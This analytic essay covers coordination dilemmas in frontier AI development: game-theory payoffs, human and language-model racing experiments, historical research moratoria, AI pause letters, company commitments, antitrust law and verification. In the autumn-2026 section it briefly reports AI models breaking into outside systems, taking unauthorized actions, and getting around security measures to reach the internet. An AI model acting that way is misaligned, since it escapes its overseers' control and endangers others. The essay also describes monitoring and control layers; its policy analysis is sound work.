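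Winners, but not losers, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds therefore faced a 30% risk in the 60% group.

Consider two players who always make the same choice. If both play safe, each gets 50 for the tie and 9 for the rounds, a total of 59. If both play unsafe, each gets 50 + 18 = 68, multiplied by the chance of escaping a setback. Playing unsafe is jointly better only if

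68 × (1 − *p*) > 59

which means a maximum risk *p* below about 13%. If only one plays unsafe, that player wins the prize and expects 121.6 × (1 − *p*), while the other gets 5.4.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, both players prefer racing. Between 13% and 51.5%, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, but none of the three groups was in that range. Between 51.5% and 92%, they would be in a trust dilemma, as the 60% and 90% groups were. Above 92%, playing safe would be better whatever the other player did.

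People in the trust dilemmas often chose unsafe development. From the second round on, players chose it 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the others. People were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted they would be. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, also didn't predict how often they chose unsafe development.

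The table makes cooperation look easier than it was, because players could change their choice each round. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that move would add only a 10% risk of a setback and raise the expected payoff from 59 to about 99. A large prize for being slightly ahead therefore tempts even a cautious player to make an unsafe move. AI companies face a similar temptation if customers flock to whichever model is slightly better.

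Players' choices depended most on their opponents' previous move. After an opponent's unsafe move, the odds that a player would make an unsafe move in the next round roughly doubled. Players who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more of them later. The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe choices. After rounds in which both sides had chosen safe development, players who were further behind chose unsafe development more often, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. The researchers chose all of these analyses after their original predictions had failed, and the analyses don't establish causes.

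The rules also leave out the main worry about AI, which is a shared catastrophe. Only the winner could suffer a setback, so an unsafe move never endangered the other player, and someone far behind could take risks without penalty. If each player's choices endangered both, some people might be more careful, while others might see little point in being careful if their opponent wasn't.

The model on which the experiment builds suggests that this difference matters less than one might expect. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who copy whichever strategies earn the most. When the prize is large and close, safe development is better for developers as a group if the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is the speed of unsafe development compared with safe. But developers adopt it without rules only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).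 If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, developers race at risks between 33% and 78% even though it leaves them worse off, so rules would help. Above 78%, they choose safe development without rules, and below 33%, rules would leave them worse off. Han and colleagues report that this still holds if developers share the harm from a setback. However, they count only the benefits and harms to developers, so their model also leaves out the public.

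### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with the human players in the two-player race. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human average of 56%, and three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People varied widely, while copies of the same model mostly behaved alike.

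These figures don't reliably rank the models by safety. The researchers checked how well another model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. When the researchers showed it the consequences of each choice, its rate of unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%, although the rules were the same. They didn't run this full check on the other models, whose choices may also have depended on the wording of the game.

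Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, which the human experiment did not include. Adding players had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, as the theory of falling behind predicts, but the pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about 85% of the time, regardless of its position in the race.

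### More than two racers

Most of the evidence on AI races comes from two-player models, but the real race has more players. Fudenberg and Koh's limit on how far companies will go still holds with more companies if each sees immediately when another stops, and Han and colleagues get broadly similar results with more developers. The results on delay and trust cover only two companies, and additional companies are likely to cause the most trouble for trust.

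In the trust dilemma at the start of this section, a company needed to be 75% sure that its rival would hold back. If one racer is enough to spoil the outcome for everyone, and rivals decide independently, a company with two rivals has to be about 87% sure that each will hold back, and a company with five has to be about 94% sure. A company that is 80% sure of each rival should hold back if it has one rival but race if it has two. A more dangerous technology would lower these thresholds, as before, but at any given level of danger, companies in a larger group need more trust in each rival.

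Two-player models also treat the players as equals who know how great the danger is. Real companies disagree about the danger and have different amounts to lose. Google has other large businesses that a catastrophe would destroy, while a start-up whose investors are losing patience may have little to protect.

In one respect, the models probably overstate how much a company loses by holding back. They assume that each company advances only through its own work, but real followers copy a good deal from the leaders, so they slow down somewhat when the leaders do.

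## How other sciences have held back together

Scientists in other fields have also had to decide whether to trust their rivals to hold back. In four well-documented cases, the researchers themselves asked for restraint: nuclear physicists in 1939, geneticists in 1974, flu researchers in 2012 and synthetic biologists in 2024. The physicists also ended up in a race against a rival that had mostly dropped out.

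### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

A neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases energy. If the atom also releases enough new neutrons, they split more atoms, and the resulting chain reaction can drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried about such a reaction since 1933. When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" because he thought a chain reaction was unlikely.

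Weart used private papers and interviews to reconstruct what followed in *Scientists with a secret*. In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to suggest that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had found the same. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's view, and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers.

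At the end of March, Szilard's group cabled Paris with a plan to protect scientists' credit for their discoveries. Authors would send papers to journals as usual to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that publication would do no harm. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists, Niels Bohr and a competing group in Washington all agreed to cooperate.

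Joliot refused. The official American history, Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes this to the publication of a single letter, but Joliot's team later remembered several reasons:

- Joliot believed in open science.
- The team expected nuclear power long before any bomb, and needed to publish first to raise money for it.
- Private copies would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.
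- They could hardly believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented agreement, which as far as they knew only two refugees were promoting.

A press release had also given Joliot and his colleagues the false impression that Americans had already published their result. Joliot therefore faced something like the trust dilemma described in the last section, with bad information about the other players. Weart thinks Joliot might have taken Szilard's plan for secrecy more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to him. Fermi did write to him two days after Szilard's first letter, but didn't mention secrecy.

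A single refusal ended the attempt. The Columbia papers went to print, and in April the French published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, read the estimate and alerted their governments.

Szilard tried again in 1940 to keep fission results secret, starting with his own paper on reactors. Fermi and a student had just found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used to build a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested hiding this, but a senior colleague persuaded him to agree. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and relied instead on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. In June, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send papers on fission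 to a committee before printing them. The committee released the harmless papers and circulated the rest to a few researchers, promising that they would be published later under their original dates. Within weeks, the committee had stopped sensitive American work on fission from appearing in print, without a government order.

A year later, France was collapsing and scientists in the countries at war were already withholding results, so Breit needed only American cooperation. He also worked through journal editors, who could hold back a paper even if its author wanted to publish it. His system lasted until wartime government secrecy replaced it.

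But the physicists had restricted only publication. The secrecy may have slowed Germany down, but it didn't slow the most advanced project, which led to the American bomb. It also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that famous names had disappeared from the journals and concluded that the United States had a nuclear programme.

### The race against a German bomb

Many scientists on that project feared that Germany was ahead, perhaps by as much as two years, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs were due.

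Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that German physicists were as clever and well informed as his own colleagues, and he was right, but he wrongly expected them to make the same decision. At about that time the Germans concluded that a bomb would take too much effort to build during the war, and kept only a modest research programme on reactors. They also misjudged their rivals. Bernstein and Cassidy (1995) describe in *Bomb Apologetics* how captured German physicists believed they were far ahead until they heard about Hiroshima.

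By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't treat this as final while definite possibilities of error remained. His standard was almost impossible to meet, since agents who find no bomb project can't prove that none exists. In November 1944, an Allied mission captured documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even on reactors. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later noted that this was eight months before the first American test.

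Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb. He said in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat* that he began to doubt the German threat as soon as he reached Los Alamos in early 1944 and saw how much effort a bomb took even with American resources. In March he heard General Groves say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When he learned late that year that Germany had given up on building a bomb, he resigned and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US Energy Department history, calls him the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons.

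In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat explained forty years later why others stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some colleagues expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let somebody else decide how their work was used. These are one man's impressions from conversations, and he had reason to judge the others severely.

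The philosopher Jonathan Glover hoped that one scientist's refusal might encourage others to refuse. Rotblat's refusal had little chance of doing that, because the security service forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. His official reason was worry about his wife in Poland. According to IEER's *Always the Target*, the scientists also did not know that officials had apparently rejected Germany as the first target as early as May 1943.

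Some of those who stayed did discuss whether to continue once the German threat that had brought many of them to Los Alamos had faded. In a 1982 interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, the physicist Robert Wilson recalled a meeting of about 20 people in early 1945. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, pointed out that governments would soon meet to found the United Nations. The group feared that the military would keep an undemonstrated bomb secret, and that those governments would then plan the peace without knowing about it. They agreed to finish the bomb and demonstrate it, partly because they thought that if they could build one, anybody could.

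The decision to start the race for the atomic bomb is easier to defend than the decision to continue it. In 1942 the Allies could not safely assume that Germany would drop out. But they had no agreed test for when the German threat would be over, and by the time it clearly was, the project had acquired other purposes. Countries can also underestimate a rival. Houghton's University of Maryland dissertation describes an American consensus that the Soviet Union would not have an atomic bomb before 1953, an estimate that was almost four years too late.

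### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until somebody had tried to evaluate the hazards. One type used animal tumour viruses, and the other could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs (Time, *Doomsday*).

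The eleven signatories included some of the leading researchers in the field and wrote as a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, a standing Szilard did not have in 1939. Any laboratory that had learned the technique could have ignored them, and many scientists protested. Even so, the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". That is hard to confirm, since a secret experiment would have left little trace.

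The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, joined by lawyers and others, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on guidelines that let most of the research resume. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required stricter precautions, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued its own guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared hazards did not appear.

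The moratorium may therefore not have prevented any accidents. But nobody knew that in 1974, and a seven-month delay was a small sacrifice for finding out more and agreeing on precautions. The moratorium was also easy to accept because it covered only particular experiments and would end with a meeting the organisers had already planned.

### Bird flu, 2012–2013

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for people. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts that an American advisory board first asked the journals to leave out some details, then changed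 its mind and voted unanimously to publish one paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that they would pause avian flu transmission experiments for 60 days. *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013) later listed the aims of the pause: to explain the benefits of the work, to describe the safety measures, and to give governments and organisations time to review their policies, which was the only aim that could have led to a decision against the research.

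The pause lasted a year because governments took longer than expected. The researchers ended it themselves in January 2013, after declaring that its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. BioWorld's *Post discussion, scientists end voluntary avian flu moratorium* reported that they made an exception for countries that had not yet decided on their rules. Kawaoka argued that the work would improve vaccines and the monitoring of wild viruses. "The greater risk is not doing research," he said, according to Live Science's *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume*.

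The voluntary pause only postponed the experiments, and later restrictions depended on who funded the work. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* notes that both teams worked under a single NIH award, so American officials had some control even over work in Rotterdam. In February 2013 the US health department set seven conditions for funding such research, including that the altered virus could arise naturally and that no safer method could answer the same question.

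In 2014 American government laboratories admitted to a series of accidents, including shipments of live anthrax. The White House then stopped funding experiments that might make flu and two related kinds of coronavirus more dangerous. The halt lasted until December 2017 at the health department, about three times as long as the scientists' own pause.

The review system that followed stopped some work, but it examined only four proposals in about seven years. It led to changes in two, funding for only the less dangerous part of a third, and the rejection of the fourth. In a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might produce such enhanced pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of this research escapes review, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring. The rules also apply only to research that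 the US government funds.

### Mirror life since 2024

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things mostly use only one form of each. A mirror organism would be made of the opposite forms. Scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating such organisms, warned others not to make them.

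Nobody has created mirror life yet, but this is weak evidence of restraint because no laboratory is able to. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, by Glickstein and four RAND colleagues (2026), puts its possible creation ten to 30 years away. No laboratory has had to abandon a finished experiment, and the synthetic biologist John Glass said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone" thought mirror life was a very bad idea.

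Scientists still have to decide where mirror-life research should stop. Mirror versions of single molecules might make better medicines, but learning to make more of them could also bring a mirror cell closer (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some scientists want to ban the research or at least restrict it heavily. Glickstein and colleagues describe the policy discussions as still emerging. Epstein found a gap in the 2024 American pathogen policy. The policy covers changes to existing pathogens, so building a new one from scratch, such as a mirror bacterium, might not require a review.

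The warning has given governments a long time to act, but it has not yet measurably reduced the risk.

### Comparison with frontier AI

Five features help explain how these attempts went. The entries are rough judgements, and four cases are too few to show which feature matters most.

| | Fission, 1939 | Recombinant DNA | Bird flu | Mirror life | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups able to do the work | A few | Many | A few | None yet | Three leaders, with others months behind |
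| Would others see a breach? | Yes, in print | Probably, in print | Probably, in print | Probably, in print | At release, but often not before |
| Money at stake | Hopes of nuclear power | Little at the time | Mainly grants | Little so far | Enormous |
| Another route to the benefits | Private exchange of results | Safer experiments | Disputed | Mirror molecules without living cells | Partly, through existing models |
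| Enforcement | None | Funding rules after the pause | Funding rules after the pause | Little so far | Little so far |

Training a frontier model costs so much that fewer organisations can do it than could join pieces of DNA in 1974, so the number of groups is not the main obstacle to AI researchers holding back together. But a small number doesn't guarantee agreement. Only a few laboratories could do the key fission experiments in 1939, and Joliot's refusal was enough to end the plan to withhold their results from publication.

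Breaches of a moratorium are harder to detect in AI than in academic biology. Geneticists could mostly rely on reading the journals to catch them, because a biologist usually has to publish to get any credit. An AI company can profit from a new model secretly by using it in its own research, so rivals who agreed to stop training would need some way to inspect one another's companies.

Money is probably the biggest difference. Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, helped found the biotechnology company Genentech two years later. If the request had come in 1980, its signers would have had to persuade investors as well as scientists. Joliot had only the prospect of an industry to protect, and even that was a reason not to hold back. AI companies already have customers, shareholders and data centres to pay for. The mirror life scientists have avoided this problem by acting early, which is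 no longer possible for frontier AI.

Whether another route gives the same benefits depends on how much a pause would cover. Geneticists could continue most of their work during the 1974 pause, and AI companies could keep selling existing models and improving their uses while they stopped training stronger ones. That would preserve many of the benefits, but not the cures that might need a more capable system. Like Kawaoka, people who expect such cures believe that the dangerous work is what will protect the public.

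AI lacks the enforcement tool that worked best in biology, control over funding. The NIH could restrict experiments in Rotterdam because it paid for them, but private investors and customers pay for frontier models. American officials have not solved this problem for pathogens either. Epstein writes that extending the rules to privately funded research would take new regulations or a new law, and the 2024 policy still left that research out. A government could instead put pressure on the few companies that make the advanced chips every developer needs, much as Breit used the journal editors. But chipmakers would have to turn away their best customers, a larger sacrifice than the editors made by giving up some papers in wartime.

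## How AI researchers and companies have tried to slow down together

Researchers first asked the whole AI industry to pause in March 2023, when the leading companies already had products to sell and investors to satisfy. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every major developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies couldn't arrange the pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

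None of the leading companies announced a pause. That April, Sam Altman said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. A six-month pause might therefore not have delayed his company much, but he didn't commit to one. Musk launched a competitor, xAI, in July.

The geneticists who wrote the 1974 letter asked for a pause in experiments they could have done themselves. Few signers of the 2023 letter could have trained a successor to GPT-4, so their signatures did not stop any developer from building one. The 2023 letter also defined its limit by how powerful a system was, which developers learn only after training it.

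In October 2025 the institute tried again, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Because the prohibition would last until those conditions were met, its supporters didn't have to explain what anyone would achieve in six months. AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories, but signing still didn't oblige anyone to do anything.

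### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined a series of AI Safety Levels loosely based on the levels of precaution in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The more dangerous a model's abilities, the stricter the security and safeguards it needed. Anthropic promised that if it became able to train stronger models before it had the safeguards for them, it would pause training until the safeguards were ready.

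Anthropic could keep this promise because it controlled its own training, and the promise depended on a condition rather than a date. But it applied regardless of what rivals did, and in the trust dilemma described earlier, a company that holds back alone does worse than if it had raced.

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. It said the world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. An appendix on competitors keeps a narrower commitment. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.

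The American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this commitment can produce a delay of weeks or months at most. It also gives Anthropic a safety reason to get ahead, since only a company with a lead has time to spare.

Critics can fairly say that Anthropic broke its word. A promise to pause matters only when pausing means giving something up, and Anthropic withdrew its promise in the same month that it admitted it could no longer argue strongly that its models posed little biological risk. Its main reason was competition, but it already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Other companies now have less reason to rely on Anthropic's next promise when deciding whether to hold back together.

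Anthropic's defenders can reply that one company's pause doesn't lower the total risk. Roger Dearnaley's rough estimate, given at the start, is that if Anthropic is the safest of three evenly matched companies, the chance of a good outcome falls from 67% to 60% when it drops out. This is a strong argument against promising to pause alone, but it doesn't apply to a conditional commitment, which is a promise to hold back only if named others do too.

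### What the employees' statement asks for

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They also wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

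The signers wanted society to have the option of taking more time if it needed to, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down. They didn't set a date, a speed limit or a level of capability that should trigger a slowdown, and they didn't promise to change their own work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording, which may partly explain why it was so mild.

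The statement's mild wording made it easy to sign. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 1,171 by July 29 and 1,324 by August 2. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. A copy of the first day's list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that Anthropic also endorsed the statement as a company. He quotes a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's 5,567 employees had signed, and he notes that xAI was conspicuously missing.

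John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Thousands of researchers may have privately wanted a slower pace before July, but none could safely assume that their rivals knew this.

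That matters in a trust dilemma. Suppose companies A and B are in the version with a 50% risk of catastrophe, where each should hold back only if it is more than 75% sure that the other will. To use some invented probabilities, say A is 90% sure that B would prefer a joint slowdown, and 80% sure that, if so, B is confident enough in A to act on that preference. A therefore puts the chance that B will hold back at 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and races. If B reasons the same way, both race although both would rather not. If both sign a public statement, each knows that the other has seen its signature. If that raises the 80% to 95%, A's estimate rises to about 86%, and A holds back.

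The July statement could do only part of this. Almost a quarter of the first day's signers were anonymous, and most of the rest don't decide what their employers train. A company that plans to race also has a reason to sign. In the same game, it gets 5 if its rival holds back and 4 if its rival races, so it wants to reassure its rival. Schulman wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

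### What the companies did in the autumn

By early September both Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed some of their work after their models broke into outside systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes how Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, gave pretraining researchers security work and paused development of new product features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. OpenAI introduced monitoring meant to alert its staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour by a model. If they can't resolve the alert in that time, the system pauses automatically, according to Fortune.

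On September 12 Amodei published the three-step plan outlined at the start. In the first step, outside evaluators with ongoing access like an employee's would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators. The second step, shared limits among companies in democratic countries, needs the other companies' agreement and, for some parts, the government's help. The third, coordination with authoritarian governments, would require ways to verify that they comply.

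Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei that day. Their companies' actions afterwards varied a good deal.

OpenAI did the most to slow down. It delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It also confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But OpenAI could delay its strongest models without slowing its business, and on September 29 it launched a large set of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant.

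For Google DeepMind, the evidence is mainly Hassabis's support and those talks with its rivals. In late November, one of its leaders attributed much of the company's recent progress to AI's help with building later models. Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement, but Meta wasn't one of the four companies that endorsed a slowdown in September. Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, did endorse it, but Musk had also signed the 2023 letter and then entered the race, so rivals have reason to wait for him to act.

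None of these commitments cover Chinese developers. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than eight weeks after Amodei's September essay. Amodei has welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline might help each government trust the other's account of an accident, but it wouldn't limit what anyone trains.

On November 30 Amodei announced the six-week delay to pretraining and the 14-day waiting period, which by themselves would postpone dangerous capabilities by only days or weeks. He described the wait as experimental and as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its own successors. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment. They were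 less than 2% of the July headcount, but they came from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models), the teams that push the frontier forward.

These actions are better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than another statement would be, because a company that planned to race at full speed would be less willing to take them. Unlike OpenAI's September delay, Anthropic's didn't follow an incident. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded with their own essay, which proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and adjustable limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Neither company made its delay depend on the other's. Each could restart whenever it liked, and neither gave Google a reason to stop.

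### Competition law

American law makes it risky for companies to go further. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to improve its products more slowly, but if competitors agree to do so, their customers may get worse products for the same money, which is the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent.

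Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. They want to represent subscribers across the country and are asking for triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and cites no leaked emails or secret meetings. The plaintiffs describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They don't claim that the companies' safety fears are fake.

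Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman replied that OpenAI could begin without an exemption. The plaintiffs treat the request as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead as evidence of intent. They also cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

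A court may well decide that four executives who say they favour a slower pace haven't agreed to slow down. But the suit shows why it is hard for the companies to escape a trust dilemma. Each has to convince the others that it will slow down if they do, and the clearer its assurances are, the more they look like an illegal agreement.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept safety as a justification for suppressing competition. An expert contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason to doubt that courts could weigh AI safety against competition at all.

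Most of the Chamber's contributors opposed a special exemption. Several thought existing law could already separate genuine safety cooperation from a simple agreement to compete less, and one recalled that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that kept competitors out. But many wanted guidance from the authorities. The Justice Department can tell companies in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can give an advisory opinion. A business review letter could cover a limited arrangement, such as telling rivals about a dangerous test result. Getting one for an agreement on how fast everybody may train would be harder, and the letter wouldn't prevent customers from suing.

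The companies wanted more than that and asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration suspects them of "moat-digging", or protecting themselves from new competitors. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and freedom from competition law. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

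A law that limited the pace directly would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making an agreement with one another. A company that wanted to hold back would only need to trust that the government would be able to enforce the law, rather than trusting its rivals' promises.

### Checking models that outsiders can't see

A government or a rival also needs to know whether a company is keeping to a limit. The public sees a model only when the company releases it, which may be months after employees start using it. A company could announce a pause in training and continue in private, or train one large model while describing it as several small experiments.

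The 14-day wait is even harder to check than a halt in training, because it concerns how employees use a model that already exists. An evaluator would need records of when training finished, which model researchers used for each request, and whether the work was meant to improve capabilities or safety. The rule also covers only models that advance the frontier, so someone has to decide whether a slightly better version counts, and the company has a stake in that decision.

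Evaluators with access similar to an employee's could do much of this. If the same organisation worked inside several companies, it could tell each of them only whether the others were complying. The companies wouldn't have to reveal their methods, and they might run less risk under competition law because they would exchange so little information. But METR's recent study of Anthropic shows how difficult this arrangement can be. Anthropic kept much of the key evidence out of the published report, so other companies have to rely on METR's judgement.

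The evaluators are at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. It withdrew its 2023 promise when circumstances changed, and it could withdraw this invitation too. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to have embedded evaluators. Chinese companies would need some other arrangement, because an American law can't place inspectors in a data centre in China.

### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

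The government's main contribution so far is voluntary. On September 29 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after deployment, and prevents them from breaking into other systems.
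2. A separate team inside the company checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord makes Amodei's rivals more likely to take his first step, since they have now accepted outside evaluation in principle. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which gives them a forum the government has approved of. But the Accord doesn't require companies to give outside auditors the continuing access Amodei wants for evaluators, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. In Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei calls it only "a start",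 while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treats it as proof that the companies have accepted responsibility.

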